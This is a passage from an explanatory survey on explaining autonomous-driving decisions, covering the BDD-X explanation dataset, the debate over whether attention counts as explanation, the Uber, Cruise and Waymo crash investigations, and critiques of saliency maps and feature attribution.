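where λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. Suppose an image has only three regions, and the controller gives 0.7 of its weight to a pedestrian, 0.2 to a van and 0.1 to the road. If the generator's weights are the same, every difference of logarithms is zero and so is the sum. If the generator gives 0.2 to the pedestrian and 0.7 to the van, the sum is about 0.63. Because each term is multiplied by c, the generator pays most for neglecting a region on which the controller relied heavily. The penalty affects only where the generator's weights fall. A generator with the right weight on the pedestrian could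 still write "because the light is red".

To train the generator, Kim and colleagues collected examples of reasons in a dataset called Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation (BDD-X). It has 6,984 dashboard-camera videos of people driving, about 40 seconds each and over 77 hours in total. Paid online workers who knew US driving rules watched the videos and imagined themselves as driving instructors. For each action, they marked the start and end, then typed what the driver did and why in separate boxes. One worker, for example, described a move to the left lane and gave a school bus stopping ahead as the reason. The dataset covers over 26,000 actions.

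The researchers compared the generated reasons with the workers' reasons using three automatic measures. BLEU-4 counts shared runs of up to four words, METEOR also accepts near matches such as synonyms, and CIDEr-D gives more credit for shared wording that is rare elsewhere. Human judges also rated the output for 250 randomly chosen video clips. A sentence counted as correct if at least two of three judges rated it correct.

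| Version | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr-D | Reasons judged correct | Descriptions judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | 6.5 | 12.0 | 62.0 | 64.0% | 92.8% |
| Strong alignment | 7.1 | 12.2 | 66.1 | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Weak alignment | 7.3 | 12.2 | 69.5 | 66.0% | 93.5% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that alignment generally improves the reasons. The automatic scores support this, but less firmly than they appear to in the table. Both aligned versions in the table used a controller trained to concentrate its attention on a few regions, while the rationalization version did not. When no version used this extra training, CIDEr-D was 62.2 for strong alignment and 64.2 for weak alignment, compared with the same 62.0 for rationalization. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from concentrated attention. Concentrating attention also made the controller's predictions slightly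 less accurate.

Human raters scored the versions almost equally. Weak alignment beat rationalization by five clips out of 250, and rationalization beat strong alignment by four, differences small enough to be due to chance. The gap between descriptions and reasons was larger. Every version described the action correctly over 90 per cent of the time but gave an acceptable reason only about two-thirds of the time.

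The version tied most closely to the controller also received the lowest ratings. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller gives weight to places where a stop sign could be, and that these regions interfere with the text generator. If they are right, these places affected how the network drove even when no sign was there, but they also made it harder to generate reasons that people would accept.

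### What a high score measures

Kim and colleagues concede that the workers' sentences are themselves rationalizations. The workers did not drive the cars and could only infer the drivers' reasons from the video. The researchers also say it is "currently impossible" to obtain a ground truth for the network's own reasons. A high score therefore means that the generated explanation matches an onlooker's account of why a human driver acted.

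A controller might brake at junctions because the car in front has its brake lights on. An annotator watching the video writes "because the light is red", as most people would. A generator scored against that reason gets full marks for repeating it and loses marks for correctly mentioning the brake lights. Careful annotators would not solve the problem, because they can agree with each other and all be wrong about the network. When two annotators marked roughly the same stretch of video, their reasons were far more alike than randomly paired reasons, so they were fairly consistent.

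The controller's action may differ from the one the onlooker explained. In the setting used for the human ratings, its predicted acceleration differed from the driver's by an average of 2.7 metres per second squared. The invented car in the braking example slowed at 3.5 metres per second squared, so an average error could turn firm braking into hardly any braking. In a clip with such an error, a sentence that matched the reference would explain something the network did not do.

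Alignment did bring the sentences closer to human reasons, which Kim and colleagues call "a good sign". In one clip, the controller gave weight to the vehicle ahead, and the aligned versions produced reasons such as "because the car in front is moving slowly". The rationalization version missed that vehicle and produced "because it's turning to the right". This is some evidence that the controller's attention contains useful information about the scene. It is weaker evidence about what caused the controller's actions, because a hint about where to find the important objects would help any captioning program, whether or not the controller acted on them. The researchers also left causal filtering for future work, so alignment may have led the text to describe regions that had no effect on the driving.

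One way to improve the reference sentences is to ask the driver. Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022), in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, recorded a driving instructor explaining his decisions aloud as he drove through London. He usually announced what he saw, then what he planned, and sometimes what would have happened otherwise. The researchers criticised Kim and colleagues' explainer as opaque and built their own from decision trees, whose conditions people can read. The recorded reasons come from the driver instead of an onlooker, but there is still a gap between the driver's reasons and the machine's. The trees predict the car's action from labelled observations, and were right for 75 per cent of test cases. When they mistook a change to the right lane for driving straight on, they gave a clear explanation for an action the car had not taken: "Traffic light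 is green on ego's lane, so ego moves straight" ("ego" is the car itself).

BDD-X remained in use long after 2018. *Explanation for Trajectory Planning using Multi-modal Large Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2024) calls it pioneering and names two later systems that used it, ADAPT and DriveGPT4. *X-Blocks* (2026), an analysis of its sentences, notes that the dataset was not designed to cover driving situations evenly. In Kim and colleagues' own word counts, forms of "traffic" occur 7,486 times in the reasons and forms of "pedestrian" 649 times. A generator trained on these sentences therefore has far more examples of reasons that mention traffic than of reasons that mention pedestrians. Some newer driving models write a reason before they act, but *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) finds that existing driving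 evaluations do not directly test whether the written reason explains the car's path.

### Whether attention explains a decision

Aligned explanations depend on the assumption that attention weights show what influenced the controller. Jain and Wallace, who study language software, disputed that assumption in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on networks that classified texts or answered questions about them.

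The weights correlated only weakly with how much the prediction changed when the researchers deleted a word, and with the prediction's sensitivity to each word. On film reviews, the correlation with sensitivity was about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect that in the more complex network, the features at each position include information from the surrounding words, so a high weight on "waste" may partly reflect the words around it.

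They then searched for very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. For one hostile film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the network's score was 0.01 both times. A reader who saw only the substitute weights would draw a different conclusion about the decision. There were exceptions, such as identifying diabetes from a patient's notes, where a few words determined the prediction and moving the weights away from them changed it.

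Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substitute weights. The parts of a network that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest of it. Jain and Wallace had instead detached the weights from the network and picked new ones separately for each text, which gave them so much freedom that their success was unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers an explanation, though not necessarily the only one.

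They proposed fairer tests. One replaces the learned weights with equal weights. On two sets of news articles this made almost no difference to accuracy, so attention could not have explained much there. Another test trains a complete second network to make the same predictions with different weights. They found such networks, but the weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. They then gave both sets of weights to a simple network that considers each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the substitutes. The original weights evidently contained real information about which words matter.

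The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative attention weights can exist, and said this should concern anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that a decision may have several valid explanations and that their substitute weights might be unlikely in practice. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible. If two attention maps fit a car's braking equally well, an investigator cannot use them to decide whether it braked for the pedestrian or for the van.

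Later researchers mostly favour checking attention against something else. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a test in which Serrano and Smith removed words in order of supposed importance to see how soon the decision flipped. Rankings that combined attention with sensitivity did better than attention alone. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) takes a mathematical approach and notes that both original positions rest mainly on experiments. Other researchers tested saliency maps more generally by randomising a network's weights to see whether the maps changed.

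These results do not transfer directly to cars. Jain and Wallace thought that carefully designed networks of the type used for images might fare better, and such networks probably do mix distant parts of the input less. But both driving controllers store information from earlier frames, which can influence the steering without appearing in the current attention map. Kim and Canny also trained the same network without attention, which allows a version of the equal-weights test. On one of their datasets, city driving from the company Udacity, the average steering error was 4.15 degrees without attention and between 4.15 and 4.19 with it. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's reasoning, the attention maps from those drives are poor evidence of why the network steered as it did.

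## How investigators turned crash logs into reasons, 2018 to 2026

The researchers who trained networks to write reasons had no record of the true reasons to check the output against. Accident investigators can check their explanations against the log, question the engineers who wrote the software, and spend a year or more studying a few seconds of driving. Their reports on crashes and near misses in the United States are the most careful public examples of turning machine logs into plain reasons, though some of the first accounts were wrong or left out the most important part.

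### The Tempe log, row by row

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, published its conclusions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A companion document, the *Vehicle Automation Report*, covers the software in more detail.

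Uber supplied the data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The investigators compared Uber's record of the car's motion with data from Volvo's control modules, and the two matched. Volvo's modules did not record how Uber's software had classified objects, so that part of the timeline depends on Uber's data alone.

The table below condenses the NTSB's timeline and adds a plain sentence to each row. The car was in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (71 km/h), and Herzberg was crossing from its left.

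| Seconds before impact | Classification and predicted path | Response to the object | Plain sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle; no path | First detection, by radar | The car detected something ahead and classified it as a vehicle that was not in the way. |
| 5.2 | Other; stationary | First detection by lidar | Another sensor picked up an unknown object, which the software expected to stay still. |
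| 4.2 | Vehicle; stationary | None | The software relabelled the object as a vehicle and still expected it to stay still. |
| 3.9 | Vehicle; along the lane to the left | None | The software now expected a vehicle to drive along the next lane. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other, and between the left lane and stationary | None | The label kept changing, and no prediction put the object in the car's way. |
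| 2.6 | Bicycle; stationary | None | The software relabelled the object as a bicycle and expected it to stay still. |
| 2.5 | Bicycle; along the lane to the left | None | The software expected the bicycle to ride along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | Other; stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round it to the right | The software detected an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to pass it. |
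| 1.2 | Bicycle; in the car's lane | Passing no longer possible; braking suppressed | A crash was about to happen, and the software held off braking for one second. |
| 0.2 | Bicycle; in the car's lane | Alarm sounds; gradual slowdown planned | The software sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gently. |
| 0.02 | No change | Operator takes the wheel | The operator began to steer just before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). |

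The car slowed from 44.6 mph to 40.5 mph between 2.6 and 0.2 seconds before impact because its planned route turned right at the next junction. The software had generated the plan to slow down for that turn 3.6 seconds before impact. Someone who read only the speeds in the log could easily conclude, wrongly, that the car was already braking for the person in the road.

### Why the software never predicted her path

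Uber's software predicted an object's movement from its likely goal and its tracking history, the positions where sensors had already detected it. The software assigned the goal based on how it classified the object. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally expected to continue along that lane, but an object classified as "other" got no goal and was treated as stationary.

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. One position gives no direction or speed, so the software then based its prediction on the new label alone. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software lost the evidence of her movement each time it relabeled her. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, as at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software combined that history with the goal it assumed for a vehicle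 or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the lane.

"The car failed to recognise a pedestrian" is therefore true but incomplete. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, so the right label alone would not have been enough. It could have predicted such a crossing only from her observed speed, and only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. A better reason would be "Each time the software relabelled her, it stopped using the record of where she had been, so it never detected that she was crossing."

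By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had placed her in the car's path, and a feature called action suppression activated. Uber's software defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, in which the car would brake violently and unnecessarily.

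After the second had passed, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed if that could still prevent a crash. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gradually. The software would not brake hard merely to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

It is doubtful that suppression caused Herzberg's death, even though it used up one of the last 1.2 seconds. Removing that delay alone would have lowered the impact speed but probably not prevented the crash, because the software let braking build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, reaching the maximum of 7 takes 1.4 seconds, longer than the time that remained. The car could physically brake harder than the software allowed, at about 9 metres per second squared on that road by the Tempe police's estimate. The software had already taken 4.4 seconds from the radar's first detection to predict a collision, far longer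 than the one-second suppression.

### How the first account differed from the last

In its preliminary account of May 2018, quoted in METRO Magazine, the NTSB wrote that the software classified Herzberg "as an unknown object, as a vehicle, and then as a bicycle" and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed. The final timeline begins with "vehicle" and puts the emergency at 1.2 seconds before impact.

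The earlier order matches the lidar entries if one leaves out the radar's first detection and the later switches between labels. That may be how the difference arose, though the NTSB does not explain it. The same inconsistency appears in the *Vehicle Automation Report*, where the text gives her initial classification as "other" and the table gives it as "vehicle". Even investigators with the full data can evidently omit an entry when they turn a table into a sentence. The omission does little harm here, since a tenth of a second makes no difference and both versions describe software that failed to settle on a label.

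A more important difference concerns emergency braking. According to the preliminary account, which cited Uber, the software did not use emergency braking while it was driving, and its designers had not given it a way to alert the operator. The final report describes an alarm that sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and software that allowed hard braking only where it would prevent a crash. Readers in 2018 would have concluded that the car could not brake in an emergency. The 2019 report showed them that Uber had chosen to restrict hard braking, so they could ask whether that choice was reasonable.

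Fortune (2018) reported on the day of the preliminary account that "the car's automatic braking system was disabled". This could refer to the emergency braking Volvo had fitted, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, or to separate limits in Uber's software. Readers could not tell from the sentence which company's decision had mattered.

### One crash, several true reasons

The log shows why the software did not brake in time, but the NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention classification, prediction or braking. It gives the cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their growing complacency as contributing factors. It also lists Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient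 oversight of testing.

A camera inside the car showed that the operator spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

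The forward-facing video is easier for a layperson to understand than any log, but it is a poor guide to what the driver could have seen. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, which makes it seem that no driver could have stopped. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than in the recording.

An attentive operator, Volvo's emergency braking or better prediction software might each have prevented Herzberg's death, so investigators cannot identify a single cause with the counterfactual test alone. Volvo simulated the crash with its braking system switched on, using twenty variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in seventeen and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

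Which of these counts as *the* reason depends on the question. If Herzberg's family asked why the car did not brake, the answer would be in the table. The NTSB was asking how to prevent such deaths during road tests, and it expected unfinished software to make mistakes. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators said they met people crossing away from crosswalks. The NTSB therefore asked why the safeguards around the software had failed. A prosecutor would ask about a person's conduct, and an engineer would ask about the code. Miller found that explanations are selective, so a plain account of a crash should state the question it answers.

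Engineers can test the log's explanation by fixing the suspected fault. If the software failed because it discarded Herzberg's tracking history, a version that keeps the history should do better. Uber made that change and also allowed for pedestrians who cross anywhere. It removed action suppression, let braking build up four times as fast and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. This version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and began braking with more than four seconds left.

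That result supports the view that software could have prevented the crash, but it gives little evidence about which fault mattered most. The new software labelled Herzberg correctly from 88 metres away, so the simulation hardly tested what would happen if the label kept changing but the software kept her tracking history. The new software also contained other changes, and Uber ran the simulation itself. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it drove at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, where the repaired software was unlikely to face anything like the Tempe crash.

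### Cruise and the part of the log that regulators did not hear about

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then drove towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had responded and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the car's data. Cruise published both sets of findings in January 2024.

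Exponent found that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so the car pulled over out of traffic, as programmed, instead of staying where it was. One of the car's side cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them, so its model of the scene did not include a person under the car.

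A usable explanation of why the car moved has to include the software's error about what the car had hit: "The car moved because its software treated the crash as a minor blow to the side and did not register that a person was underneath." "The car pulled over to get out of the way of traffic" would accurately describe the rule that the software followed, but it would be a very poor explanation, since the rule applied only because of that error.

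Cruise's first public accounts left out that the taxi had dragged the woman as it pulled over. Its staff told reporters that another car had struck her first and that the taxi had braked hard. They played video of the crash in meetings with regulators the next day, but Quinn Emanuel found that they did not mention the dragging and that a poor internet connection may have kept some viewers from seeing it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, maintained that Cruise had not shown it the taxi pulling over, and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

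Cruise's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, also omitted the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. The omission made the account false, but a checker who compared each sentence with the log would have found no error, because the human driver had hit the woman first and the taxi had braked. Checkers also need to go through the log and look for important entries missing from the account.

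Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how the software responded after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, before the repaired software had driven much without a human driver, so Exponent's explanation was never properly tested on the road.

### Waymo's repair for school buses

In autumn 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, which Alphabet owns, repeatedly passed school buses in Austin that had their red lights flashing. Texas requires drivers to stop for such buses and stay stopped. Waymo explained the failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers must file when they recall vehicles.

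The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Afterward, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. A plain explanation would be "The car passed the bus because its software calculated that the car was in the way of the bus."

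This is a rather good explanation because it answers a contrastive question, why the cars began to do this in September and not before, and names a specific change that engineers could reverse or work around. Waymo altered the software so that staying still for a stopped school bus took priority over getting out of the way. It finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo linked twelve citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

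Officials in Austin doubted the repair early on. The school district told Waymo in a letter, quoted by Government Technology, that its updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo, citing 19 incidents the district had documented and asking whether the company had put an appropriate fix in place (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Neither message proves that the finished repair failed, since many of those incidents could have happened before 17 November.

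In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the repair. NHTSA will also assess what caused these later incidents.

If Waymo's explanation covered every case, a repair that removed the stated cause should have ended the violations. Unlike a satisfaction survey, this test depends on what the machine does next. A failed repair shows that something is wrong but leaves several possibilities open:

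- The stated cause was wrong from the start.
- It was right for the incidents of autumn 2025, but a different fault produces the same behaviour.
- It was right, but the engineers did not fully remove it.

A successful repair is also limited evidence that the company identified the right cause. Waymo's update included other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses, and one of those could have stopped the violations even if the company had misidentified the cause. A rule that kept the cars still beside any stopped school bus would also prevent the violations, even if nobody knew why the cars had moved before.

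The figures available so far do not show how badly the repair failed. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the repair was complete, and nearly a year passed between then and the query. If, for illustration, there had been ten incidents a month for those two months and three a month for about nine school months afterwards, there would have been 20 before the repair and 27 after it. Most of the incidents would have come after the repair, even though it had cut the monthly rate by 70 per cent.

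To check this, the public would need the number of incidents and the distance driven. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA marked the total as confidential. Access to vehicle data is also often disputed in court. Bot Mutiny also quotes Waymo's reply that it had "received no citations since March". Citations count only the violations that someone recorded and penalised, so the number could fall without any change in how the cars drive.

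### When the reason is a remote worker's answer

One incident after the repair has a published timeline, which does not fit Waymo's explanation from the recall. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. A school bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and an empty Waymo car travelling towards it was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

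After the Waymo car stopped and contacted remote assistance, a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, three of them after the Waymo car had stopped and before it contacted remote assistance, and none of the vehicles crashed.

A fair plain sentence would be "The car stopped for the bus, asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were on, and drove past after the worker wrongly answered no." Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car had calculated that it was blocking the bus. If it had not, the worker's error would be a second cause of the same visible behaviour, and the recall could have completely removed the autumn 2025 fault without preventing this incident.

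That sentence does not yet give a root cause, and the NTSB's preliminary account leaves the probable cause open. The NTSB has not explained why the worker answered "No", what the worker could see on the screen, or why the software needed to ask about signals that were presumably obvious to a human witness and in footage from the bus's other cameras. Nor has it published what the car would have done without an answer. Different findings would call for different repairs, such as clearer video for the worker, better training, or software that does not let one mistaken reply override a stop arm its own cameras can detect.

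Investigators now need evidence from outside the car to explain what it did. A log of sensor readings and brake commands would show that the car stopped properly and then drove off, but not why. To find the reason, an investigator would need the question the car sent, the accompanying images, the reply and the time of each. As in Tempe, an accurate account could place the blame on either a person or the software.

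The NTSB has since described remote staff in another role. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car was travelling at 17 mph and stopped in its lane almost immediately after the impact. A remote worker, also in Novi, called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb. The worker's actions explain why the car moved after the collision, not why it hit the child. An explanation that mentioned only "remote assistance" would not distinguish this case from the earlier one.

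Audacy reported that the NTSB had added another incident, which happened in Austin on 25 March 2026, to its investigation. Koopman, a safety researcher, argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall did not fully solve the problem. Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo's cars will keep driving past schools during that time, and the company can change their software in days.

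## The case against explaining after the fact, 2018 to 2026

Most post-hoc explanations come from software that has only a trained network and its inputs, whereas crash investigators can consult logs and engineers. Since 2018, critics have argued that nobody should depend on such explanations when a decision can hurt people. Their weakest objection applies only to certain saliency maps, while their strongest would hold even if every explanation were true.

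### Saliency maps that survive a scrambled network

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned to look for, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so they replaced the weights of image-classification networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the maps after each step.

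The simplest method the researchers tested computes the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Its maps changed when they scrambled the network's weights, so it passed. Guided Backpropagation also computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which produces cleaner pictures. Its maps did not change, however many layers the researchers scrambled. For a photograph of a small bird, the map still outlined the bird when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients while the image fades in from black, gave a mixed result. The bird stayed visible, but the map soon changed in which pixels it showed as counting for or against the answer.

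In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so the network could only memorise them. It learned more than 95 per cent of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero.

Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. The two can look very similar. A map that outlines a pedestrian might therefore convince a juror that the car braked for the pedestrian, even though an untrained network would have produced the same outline.

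Later papers weakened this result without overturning it. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) suspected that the choice of images had caused some of the failures. A picture of a single digit contains nothing else to highlight, so a trained and an untrained network may both yield the correct map. The researchers built tasks from pairs of photographs in which only one photograph determined the right answer. For an espresso next to a baboon, the trained network's map covered only the espresso, while an untrained network's map covered both. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation passed the check it had previously failed.

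Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that noise raises a map's score on the scrambling test. A map of random dots changes completely whenever the software recomputes it, so it scores very well even though it explains nothing. They also found that blurring the regions Guided Backpropagation ranked highest affected the network's answer more than blurring the gradient's top regions did, although the gradient had scored better on the scrambling test. Part of the reason is that scrambling the last layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If those earlier layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank both before and after the scrambling.

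Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats it as necessary but adds that a method can pass and still be uninformative in practice. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as one of several checks and finds that some versions of a newer mapping method react less than others when the last three layers are scrambled.

Tests on driving software have given fairly encouraging results. The saliency maps in *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) became meaningless when the network's weights were random, as they should. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would shift a network's steering, and mapped the pixels that changed. Scrambling the whole network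 reduced the correlation with the original map from 1.00 to 0.56, so the maps depended substantially on training but also on the picture. In *SPHINX* (2026), researchers hid the regions that an explanation marked as most important to a driving network. The network's steering clearly changed, mostly before it had committed to a turn.

The scrambling test can rule out particular maps for particular purposes, but it does not discredit post-hoc explanation as a whole. Adebayo and colleagues offered it as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

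### Rudin's argument for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) objects to the whole practice of explaining black boxes after the fact. A black box is a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow. Rudin treats an explanation as a second model that imitates most of what the black box does. If the second model matched the black box everywhere, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. If it doesn't match everywhere, the explanation must be wrong in some cases.

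An imitation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and users cannot tell when. For a car, even a much higher rate of agreement could be worthless. Suppose one decision in every 1,000 is an emergency stop. An imitation that always predicts "drive on" would match 99.9 per cent of the car's decisions but miss every emergency stop.

Two models can also give the same answer for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to forecast reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the simple model could have used race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never did. Saliency maps don't show the reason at all. Rudin shows two for a photograph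 of a husky, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

She proposes using models that people can read in the first place. In Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She expects equally accurate interpretable models to exist often, because when many models fit the same data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple.

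Rudin wrote that "Explanations must be wrong", but her argument applies only to a model that tries to reproduce another model's behaviour in every situation. Many explanations don't try to do that. "The car braked because a person was stepping out from behind a parked van" leaves out nearly everything the software computed, but it can still be true of that stop. Jacovi and Goldberg treated faithfulness as a matter of degree for much the same reason.

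Her proposal is also harder to apply to driving than to criminal sentencing. Her main examples come from sentencing, credit, medicine and image classification, and she finds that simple models match complex ones mainly when the data consist of meaningful features. A planner's list of objects, positions and speeds contains such features, but a camera image does not. For images, she describes networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples, such as the head of a typical sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. But naming a bird is much easier than driving through traffic. Her stricter rule also would not apply if an end-to-end model drove better than every readable one.

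A readable rule can also be unsafe. Uber's engineers knew that their software held back emergency braking for one second because they had designed it to do so. But the software's separate labels, predictions and plans helped the NTSB work out what had gone wrong, which supports Rudin's view that readable models are easier to troubleshoot.

Another response is to build one network that produces the action and the reason together. In *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025) expect this to eliminate mismatches between the two. However, *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) notes that learned reasoning does not always shape a car's plan.

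### What attribution scores cannot tell

The next objection is a mathematical proof about a narrower group of methods. A feature attribution method gives each input a score for its contribution to one output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output in this case and its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline.
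- A method is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs. According to the theorem, a user who has only an input's score from such a method may do no better than guessing how the model would respond if that input changed. A positive score does not mean that raising the input would raise the output, and an input with a score of zero may still affect the output.

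Two invented braking models show how this can happen. Each has one input, the distance to a pedestrian, and the baseline gives equal weight to distances of 30 and 60 metres. The table gives each model's braking in metres per second squared.

| Distance to pedestrian | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 14 m | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 15 m (the event) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 16 m | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 30 m (baseline) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
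| 60 m (baseline) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Both models average 1.0 over the baseline, so any complete method must give the distance a score of 3.5 − 1.0 = 2.5 in both. But if the pedestrian were a metre closer, model A would brake harder and model B would brake more gently. A passenger who learned that "the distance contributed 2.5" could not tell which model was driving. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two ways a model might behave near the event, and for any score.

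The proof requires that the input can vary around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It also requires that the user is dealing with a family of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size, that can behave in almost any way near the event and differently elsewhere. If the user knows that the model is linear, the scores are informative. The plain gradient is also reliable for small enough changes.

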